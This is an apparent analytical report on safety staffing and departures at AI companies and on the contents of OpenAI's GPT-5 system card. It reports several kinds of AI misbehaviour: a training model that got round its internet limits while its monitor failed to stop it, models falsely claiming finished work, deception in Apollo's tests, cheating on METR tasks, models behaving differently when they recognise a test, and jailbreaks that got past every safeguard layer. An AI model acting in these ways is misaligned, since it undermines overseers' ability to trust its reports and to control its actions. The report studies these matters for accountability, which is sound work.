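- **Safety staff by function**, in full-time equivalents on a fixed date. Alignment and interpretability, testing, safeguards, policy and investigations, security, and content enforcement would each have their own line.
- **Total staff**, with research and engineering shown separately from sales and administration.
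- **Computing power used for safety research**, as a share of all the computing power used for research. Monitoring of released models would be a separate figure.
- **Working time spent on safety tests** for each major release, including the time of outside testers.

Separate headcounts for each kind of work would be more useful than a perfect definition of "safety staff". Readers could decide for themselves whether to count security, and companies would have less reason to stretch the definition.

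A yearly percentage would reveal very little to competitors, though companies may object to publishing it and could reasonably worry about sharing detailed plans. Anthropic's filing already includes its total staff and computing costs. An obvious place for it to publish the rest is its public benefit report, which it plans to issue every year. The first part of the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is about technical safety, and in the foreword Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work.

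If a company would publish only one of these figures, the most valuable would be the share of research computing that its safety teams receive. Outsiders can roughly estimate headcount from profiles, papers and job advertisements, but those sources don't show that share.

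## What has happened when safety teams were closed or lost people?

OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and may have closed a fourth in July 2026. Its system cards still report tests for the dangers that the fourth team handled. Long-term research and trust between some safety staff and the company's managers seem to have suffered more.

### Superalignment and AGI Readiness, 2024

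OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had pledged. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had described it as having about 20 people. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once, according to Lawfare. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to products. Leike also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute".

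OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its wider research. Within weeks it also announced the Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its board members, VentureBeat reported. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a company can take a risk seriously and still disagree with one team about how to reduce it. But OpenAI itself had decided how much computing power to pledge, so Leike's complaint about computing power is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

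More people left that summer. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, believed resignations had badly depleted the staff working on the dangers of very advanced AI. The article named eight people who had left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, a competitor.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company and the wider world on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. One of his reasons was that OpenAI limited what he could publish. When the team closed, which neither side disputed, OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and spread the other members across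 the company.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a small team that explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI said this work would continue elsewhere in the company. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left in July. Despite its name, the team did not train or test models for alignment research, so its closure matters less for system cards than headlines suggested.

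The same month, the press reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to CNN (2026), the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from the company's investigation.

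Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI during the July reorganisation that put safety and research under one vice president. Gizmodo joked that OpenAI's head of safety always seemed to be leaving, and listed Leike, Brundage, Heidecke and Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on mental health. The four held different jobs, but a company that loses four senior safety people in just over two years also loses much of its knowledge of why it made earlier decisions.

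The most disputed case is OpenAI's reported closure of its preparedness team, which the company denies. Writing for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, Bilge (2026) objected in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that the news came just after OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. The preparedness team existed to make this kind of judgement.

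The Financial Times's report and OpenAI's denial conflict less than they seem to. A reporter could fairly call the switch to separate subject leads the end of a team, and the company could fairly reply that the work continues. Later events support the company on that narrower point, because they show that testing continued and could still stop a launch. In September OpenAI published a system card for Astra with biology and cybersecurity results, and around the end of the month it shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

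### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

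OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers it dismissed had handled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Journal's report was about confidential information that the three had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation.

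The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied telling the news site The Information about concerns that Astra would be hard to monitor. They wrote that the abrupt firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the case to end METR's work or narrow its access.

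Each of the three also gave a separate account on social media:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but the department had not finished the job.
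- **Balesni** said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter added that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found several violations, but did not describe them or connect them to METR or Hugging Face.

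Many of these claims are compatible. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something it did not cover. Wang may have asked IT to close her access and still have read email she should not have. An outsider could not settle the matter without knowing what information the three shared, with whom, and which rule applied.

*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese-language article by 爱范儿, reports that Achiam, by then a former employee, thought safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he also thought OpenAI had said too little, because whether such a damaging step was reasonable depends heavily on the kind of information involved. He is right, and OpenAI could describe the kind of information without revealing its content.

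In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he sent the board a memo about weak security. By his account, which Mowshowitz relayed in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to the firing. The two cases give OpenAI's safety staff a reason to be careful about what they say and to whom, though both are disputed and don't prove that the company punishes dissent.

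### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in The Atlantic two days after the news of the dismissals. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events.

Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He was still advertising for a safety transparency editor on 10 September, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, another Chinese account of the essay.

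Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems, and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, but a model in training then got around the limits on its internet access. The monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as it was designed to, and staff stopped the training by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Robinson also criticised Anthropic, which had switched off some of its own protections through a configuration error.

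Robinson then turned to a warning from Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Christiano had written that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, trial and error has to end, because a company cannot learn from a mistake it does not survive and so has to get things nearly right the first time.

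Robinson saw a better model in nuclear plants and busy airports, which rely on layers of backup and slow, careful planning. The aim is to keep an "occasional and inevitable human error" from leading to disaster, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He wanted AI companies to bring in that knowledge.

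He also wanted new science before anyone builds much stronger systems. Researchers have no full definition of alignment, and evaluation awareness makes their tests less reliable. He was therefore warning readers not to rely too heavily on the behaviour tests in launch reports, a dozen of which he had overseen.

Robinson thought new rules would not be enough because the underlying problem was a culture of constant sprinting and overconfidence. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He also concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

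In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. These measures address the failures Robinson listed, but not his claim that a company in a hurry will keep producing new ones.

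OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in a 2025 post, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. It said that AGI would arrive as a series of gradually more useful systems, not in one jump, so a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. Brundage replied that the post tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

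The disagreement depends on how bad the next failure could be. Releasing systems and learning from small failures is reasonable if each system is only a little more dangerous than the last, but not if one failure could be irreversible. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and its own new director warned of irreversible loss of control, so Robinson has the stronger argument for the most capable models. That argument is much less persuasive for problems like a chatbot that is too eager to agree with people.

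The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is useful but incomplete. Both industries also learned a great deal from accidents. An engineer who adds a backup pump knows what a pump does and how it fails, but nobody yet understands a large AI model that well. Practices borrowed from these industries, such as independent backups and automatic shutdown, would still have helped in the case Robinson described, where training continued after an alarm went off.

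Many readers were more interested in his motives. Some commenters on the forum Hacker News suspected him of speaking up only after making his money, and one reader on X wanted every such resignation letter to disclose the author's shares. Disclosure would be a good habit, but money is a poor reason to reject this essay, because the account of the alarm that failed to stop the training came from OpenAI's own report.

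### Departures from Anthropic and Google

Safety staff have also left OpenAI's competitors, though OpenAI gets the most attention. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter. According to Tech Brew (2026), he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. That same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Both departures were reported as part of a wave of safety departures, although Hitzig mainly objected to what advertising would do with people's private conversations.

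When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, he said of it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) records that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, and several other senior staff there had signed a July letter about the possible need to slow AI development. Employees who stay may therefore be just as worried as those who leave.

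Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google that September, both to join METR. Each developer lost an experienced researcher, but the public may gain, because METR examines developers' claims from outside and needs people who know how developers work.

### People moving the other way

Some safety specialists have moved towards the companies, and Christiano is the most important example. He led alignment work at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4. 新智元 reports that he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026. The committee can delay a launch, so his appointment gives an alignment specialist a say in that decision. It does not replace the researchers who left, because a director reviews evidence that other people produce.

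The companies are also hiring. OpenAI's search for a transparency editor and Anthropic's search for specialists in nuclear and biological weapons suggest that they still want more safety staff. News coverage tends to miss this because resignations are more newsworthy than new hires.

### What former staff are allowed to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused and gave up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, but he still had to keep the company's secrets. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from the promise. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used similar terms in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

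In a June 2024 open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, employees of several companies asked for an end to such agreements where risks are concerned, and for protection from retaliation. That summer, US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it follows the non-retaliation rules that it imposes on its own suppliers. Senator Schatz's office published their letter.

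Confidentiality agreements remain, and companies have good reasons for them, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the same agreements can hide a badly run test. They also make disputes such as the October dismissals lopsided, because the researchers cannot publish the material they shared to show that it was harmless, while OpenAI can publish its evidence but has chosen not to. Because former employees may be bound by these agreements, their silence does not show that all was well.

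### What can an outsider infer?

None of these companies publishes turnover for its safety staff, so reported departures can't be compared with those in an ordinary year. If 15% of employees left each year, a figure used here only for illustration, a safety staff of 200 would lose 30 people a year even if nothing were wrong. That is far more than the press has named at OpenAI in any year. A team of 20 would lose three. Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation when both heads of a team that size leave in the same month, as happened at Superalignment.

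Short tenures can also result from fast hiring rather than high turnover. Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. If a company doubles in size every year, at most one employee in eight can have been there for three years, even if nobody leaves.

A reader can check whether a team was only renamed or its work was lost by looking for that work in later system cards. The table shows the results for OpenAI's four teams, based on the Astra card of September 2026.

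| Team | Where the work went | What the Astra card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Other research teams | Tests of alignment and of whether people can monitor the model's reasoning |
| AGI Readiness | The chief economist and other teams | No test to look for, because the team gave policy advice |
| Mission Alignment | Other teams | No test to look for, because the team explained the company's mission |
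| Preparedness | Three subject leads under the head of safety, according to OpenAI | Biology and cybersecurity tests, compared with capability thresholds |

This method works best for preparedness, whose work produced scores. It works badly for Superalignment, which studied how to control systems much smarter than people, because a company could abandon that research and still publish a full set of alignment tests on its current model.

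A missing test does not always mean that a team has failed, either, because the company may have changed its policy. OpenAI's cards in 2024 reported how persuasive its models were. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the dangers tracked by its Preparedness Framework, which Robinson helped to write, and GPT-5's card covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement instead. Readers who find a gap should look for a stated reason before attributing it to a departure.

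Fear among the staff would be harder to detect. If the October dismissals have made people at OpenAI more cautious, they may raise fewer doubts about a test or share less with an outside assessor, which would make a card based on their work look more reassuring. The researchers' worry about METR is easier to check, because future OpenAI cards should show whether METR still takes part and how much access it gets. If its role shrinks without a good explanation, the researchers' warning will look much more credible.

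## What does OpenAI's GPT-5 system card contain?

More than half of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers severe dangers, especially biological weapons, and about 1% covers how OpenAI trained the models. The company published the card on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. The results show what OpenAI tested and disclosed at the time, but they are a poor guide to what AI can do now because newer models have overtaken GPT-5.

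The shares in this table are estimates from the amount of text in the web version, where charts count for little.

| Part of the card | Share of the text | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2% | The models and the main safety decision |
| Data and training | 1% | Kinds of training data, how the models learn to reason |
| Everyday safety tests | 22% | Forbidden content, flattery, false statements, deception, health |
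| Red teaming | 6% | Violent attacks, hidden instructions, Microsoft's tests |
| Reasoning traces | 2% | Added in April 2026 |
| Preparedness Framework, opening | 2% | How OpenAI ran the tests for severe dangers |
| Biology tests | 9% | Laboratory knowledge, compared with experts |
| Cybersecurity tests | 13% | Practice break-ins, with one case study |
| AI self-improvement tests | 10% | Software and research tasks, METR's findings |
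| Underperforming on purpose | 4% | Apollo Research's findings |
| Biology safeguards | 20% | Filters, account bans, red teaming, remaining risk |
| Appendices | 6% | Scores for smaller models, instructions for a grading model |
| References | 3% | |

### The models and their training

GPT-5 is a group of models. In ChatGPT, a program called a router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Smaller versions take over when users reach their usage limits. OpenAI compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3, the models they replaced. It matters which model a score belongs to, because gpt-5-main did worse than its predecessor on several tests while gpt-5-thinking usually did better.

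OpenAI describes the training data in a single paragraph. The data came from the public internet, partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI filtered it to reduce personal information and to keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving children. The card doesn't list the datasets or give their sizes, the size of the models, or the computing power used to train them. An outsider can't tell how much technical biology the models learned from, although biology takes up more of the card than any other subject.

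### Everyday safety tests

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond to risky requests with "safe completions", which offer as much help as the safety rules allow, whereas earlier models either helped or refused. For example, the model might explain a biological process in general terms but leave out the laboratory steps. This approach suits questions that could come from either a student or an attacker.

OpenAI tested whether the models produce forbidden content by running them on two sets of conversations and having another AI model grade the answers. Recent models score almost perfectly on the older set, so it no longer shows which models are better, and OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing those scores. The newer set has longer, harder conversations that resemble real use.

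On the newer set, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual answers and judged them low in severity. OpenAI also found that gpt-5-main had become worse at following instructions from OpenAI and software developers when a user tried to override them. The company promised improvements in all these areas. Publishing these declines makes the rest of the card more believable. But OpenAI released the model anyway, and the card includes no rule for how large a decline would have delayed the release.

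Flattery was a sensitive issue for OpenAI because it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o earlier in 2025 for being too eager to agree with users. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for flattery, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used flattery scores in training, so a good result on a similar test is not surprising. Early trials with real users are better evidence, and in these flattery fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

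OpenAI also reports that gpt-5-thinking makes fewer false statements than o3. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, with web browsing on, its share of incorrect factual claims was 65% smaller. An AI model checked the claims, and human reviewers agreed with it 75% of the time. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the AI checker tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did. On open-ended factual questions from public test sets, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without the web. There, gpt-5-thinking gave false answers 40% of the time and o3 46%.

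#### Deception

OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it did. The older o3 sometimes claimed to have finished work it had not done. To reduce this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting so. Some coding tasks lacked something essential, some web tools returned errors, and some questions referred to an image that was not there. The company then tested the model on similar problems:

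| Test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Questions with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These impressive gains came on tests that closely match the training. Outside researchers created a fourth test, AbstentionBench, which contains questions that nobody can properly answer. On this test, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should decline to answer, compared with 44% for o3. The much smaller gain suggests that the model learned to be honest about obstacles like those in its training more than about unanswerable questions in general.

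OpenAI also ran a monitor on a large sample of conversations representative of real use. The monitor, another AI system that read the models' chains of thought, flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's. In a separate check, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses (its recall).

Out of 100,000 gpt-5-thinking responses, the monitor would flag about 2,100, of which about 1,700 would be deceptive. It would miss about 300 other deceptive responses, so the true rate would be about 2%, very close to the reported one. But this assumes that the monitor is as accurate in real use as it was in the check. OpenAI does not say how common deception was in the conversations it used for the check, and the monitor's precision falls as deception becomes rarer.

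The 2.1% also includes both minor and serious cases. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category. It more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them, although in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite. OpenAI called it "concerning" that the model might still deceive users in a small fraction of conversations.

### Red teaming

OpenAI reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on red teaming. They averaged about 12 hours each, which is enough time for a serious attempt but short for imitating a determined attacker.

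In one test, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement. They tried to get help with planning violent attacks from gpt-5-thinking and o3 at the same time, without knowing which was which, and rated the answers. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65% of the time, mainly because it gave less detail. The comparison is well designed, but it doesn't show whether either model is safe enough.

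Two other groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI fixed some before the release and planned further work on others.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, ran its own tests over several weeks, with more than 70 experts and software that produced almost a million hostile conversations. It concluded that gpt-5-thinking was among OpenAI's safest models, but found that the model could better recognise and respond to people in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI had seen the same weakness in earlier models. It wrote in the card that this area was hard to measure and that it was still developing reliable tests.

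### Why did OpenAI treat GPT-5 as High in biology?

OpenAI's main decision in the card is to treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but described it as "on the cusp".

The test results were mixed. OpenAI gave a helpful-only version of the model questions about the practical problems of laboratory work and compared it with experts:

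- **Virology:** On 350 questions about experiments that had gone wrong, every model did better than the typical expert, who scored 22.1%.
- **Published laboratory methods:** On 108 questions about finding mistakes in well-known procedures, every model did worse than the typical expert, who scored 42%.
- **Hands-on knowledge:** On questions whose answers people usually learn only by doing the work, every model beat a score of 63%, which marked the top fifth of experts with PhDs. None beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus, and o3 still scored highest.

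On TroubleshootingBench, a newer test of unpublished methods, gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point above o3. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model separately, also found it broadly similar to o3. OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, so the scores alone don't explain why it treated gpt-5-thinking as High.

OpenAI said it did this mainly to prepare for future updates to gpt-5-thinking that might be more capable. It had made the same choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. In that product's system card, OpenAI argued that each new model might seem only slightly more capable than the last, even as the small steps together crossed the threshold. A company that waits for clear proof could therefore release several dangerous models before it gets any.

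The decision meant that OpenAI needed the stronger safeguards for GPT-5, because under its framework it may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It had already built most of these safeguards for ChatGPT agent, so caution required less additional work.

Erring on the side of caution was sensible, but it leaves the threshold unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the definition of High could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. The GPT-5 card does not resolve this or give a score that would have counted as definitive evidence. Readers can see that OpenAI took precautions early, but they could not use the same method to predict its next decision.

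### Cybersecurity and AI research

OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below the High capability level in cybersecurity. The hardest test was a set of five simulated networks, in which a model had to plan and carry out a complete break-in. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the simplest network in 2 of 30 attempts and did much better with hints.

The smaller model's higher score is odd. OpenAI thinks gpt-5-thinking probably scored lower because it usually stopped working sooner. If so, its score partly reflects how long it worked, and better elicitation might have raised it. OpenAI acknowledges that its results in general are a lower limit on what the models can do.

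Pattern Labs, an AI security company, ran separate tests with a limit of 50 steps per challenge. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The card includes a long account of one challenge that o3 had failed. gpt-5-thinking first attacked its target directly without success, then searched the network, worked out how the machines communicated and impersonated one of them. Readers can see how the model recovered from a failed attempt, which can't be seen from a success rate.

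OpenAI's third category of severe danger is AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the development of its successors. The tests included reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, entering machine learning competitions and replicating published research. The hardest test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. gpt-5-thinking scored highest of any model, at 2%. Although 20 problems is a small sample, a model that fails nearly all of them is clearly not doing the job of a research engineer.

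### What METR found

METR had three weeks to look for dangers from gpt-5-thinking acting on its own. It judged that the model probably could not speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control. METR expected the same to be true of a somewhat better model, provided the improvement was no larger than the step from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. The first conclusion does not rule out a much smaller speed-up that would still matter.

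METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the human completion time increases. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. For gpt-5-thinking this was about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3.

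METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the two-hour figure is how long a task takes a person, not how long GPT-5 works at a time. An AI system is usually several times faster when it succeeds. The person is more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the project well. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

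METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. That interval includes o3's estimate, so the size of the improvement is unclear. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR recalculated the figures for 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier ranges.

METR also checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose. An AI monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. But METR's staff read some of the reasoning and found that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested and changed its approach. In one run it correctly named METR and the exact task.

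Cheating was more common. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases in which the model cheated on the tests. How such cases are scored can change a time horizon a great deal. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

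In addition to using test scores, METR gave OpenAI a list of the assumptions behind its conclusions and asked for information about each one. OpenAI answered, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide bad reasoning and knew of no internal tools that would greatly improve the model's performance. METR said these answers made it much more confident than it had been in earlier evaluations. The card does not describe any way for METR to check OpenAI's answers.

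METR also warned that any testing done just before release can come too late for some risks. A model that can sabotage research or copy itself is already dangerous inside the company, and thieves could steal it before the public uses it. If METR had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would have passed before METR got access to the model. It therefore recommended testing during training, or leaving a wide enough safety margin to cover the next stage of development.

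### What Apollo Research found

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, ran 26 tests with more than 4,600 runs in total. It found deceptive actions in about 4% of gpt-5-thinking's runs and 8% of o3's. The helpful-only version was deceptive in 28% of its runs.

Apollo designed these situations to elicit deception, so the 4% is not comparable with the 2.1% that OpenAI measured in ordinary conversations. In one test, the model was under pressure to report false results, for example to keep an aircraft in service. When Apollo gave it that goal, it acted deceptively in 3.4% of runs. When Apollo also told it that the goal was its only measure of success, the figure rose to 20.7%, and the model often cited that wording as justification. The overall rate depends heavily on how many of the tests put this much pressure on the model.

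The fall from 8% to 4% is also hard to interpret because of evaluation awareness. Apollo found that gpt-5-thinking often reasoned about what the test was for or what the grader wanted. It showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it behaved deceptively. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

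The safeguards get a fifth of the card, more than the biology tests that led to them. OpenAI planned for two kinds of misuse: a novice who gets help making or using a known biological threat, and an expert who gets help making, modifying or using one. The safeguards form several layers:

1. **Training.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on other sensitive biology.
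2. **A topic filter.** A fast program checks whether a conversation is about biology.
3. **A reasoning monitor.** If it is, a slower model judges whether the answer is safe to show.
4. **Account checks.** Automated systems and human specialists look for users who keep seeking dangerous help. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. This makes the account checks harder, because OpenAI may see only the developer's account, not the person typing. OpenAI added a way for developers to label their users, so that it could block one person without blocking the developer's other users. The labels were optional at first, but OpenAI could cut off a developer who declined to use them after repeated dangerous requests.

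With training as the only safeguard, gpt-5-thinking gave acceptable answers to 92.1% of the difficult prompts that biology specialists had written to get past that training, compared with 82.9% for o3. The other layers have to deal with the remaining 8%. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. About a third of what it flagged was harmless, so the safeguards also block some legitimate work. OpenAI chose this balance because it considered missing dangerous content worse than flagging harmless content.

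Several groups then attacked the system:

- **Biology PhDs:** 19 people spent about 380 hours over 10 days and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a weapon and that its monitor would have blocked all three.
- **Gray Swan:** People on this AI security company's public testing platform made 28,367 attempts, of which just under 1% got past the model. OpenAI checked 60 of the successes. Its monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two turned out to be grading mistakes.
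- **FAR.AI:** This research organisation spent 80 hours and found several partial weaknesses. It also found one possible way past the monitoring, but the model's answers became much worse.
- **The UK AI Security Institute:** This government body found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's training. One of them got past every layer.

The last result is the most serious. OpenAI was still fixing the bypass when it published the card. The institute had advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack, including access to the monitor's design and chain of thought. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the same attack would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account. That is plausible, but the defence then depends on staff noticing the attacker in time.

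### Why did OpenAI accept the remaining risk?

OpenAI expected that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks or months. The attacker would therefore need a jailbreak that kept working across many questions, and would have to avoid a ban while using it. OpenAI also offered rewards to outsiders who reported such jailbreaks and had a team ready to fix them.

The argument is reasonable, and it correctly treats the safeguards as a system in which no single layer has to be perfect. The evidence about detection is its weakest part. The GPT-5 card has no figures for how many dangerous users OpenAI finds or how long this takes. In an earlier test for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of red teamers' conversations through its review process, and staff banned the accounts. This showed that the process could work, but OpenAI had put every active red teamer in the queue for human review, so it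 was a poor test of whether staff could find an attacker among millions of ordinary users.

OpenAI lists four remaining risks, each of which it considers acceptable: unclear boundaries in its biology policy, users who collect dangerous information piece by piece, customers with permission to use a less restricted model, and developers whose users OpenAI cannot see.

For the second risk, the GPT-5 card relies on a study in which novices got little help from AI. The study comes from the July card for ChatGPT agent, and participants used that product, not GPT-5. People with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one using only ordinary web searches and the other using ChatGPT agent as well. Average scores were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other.

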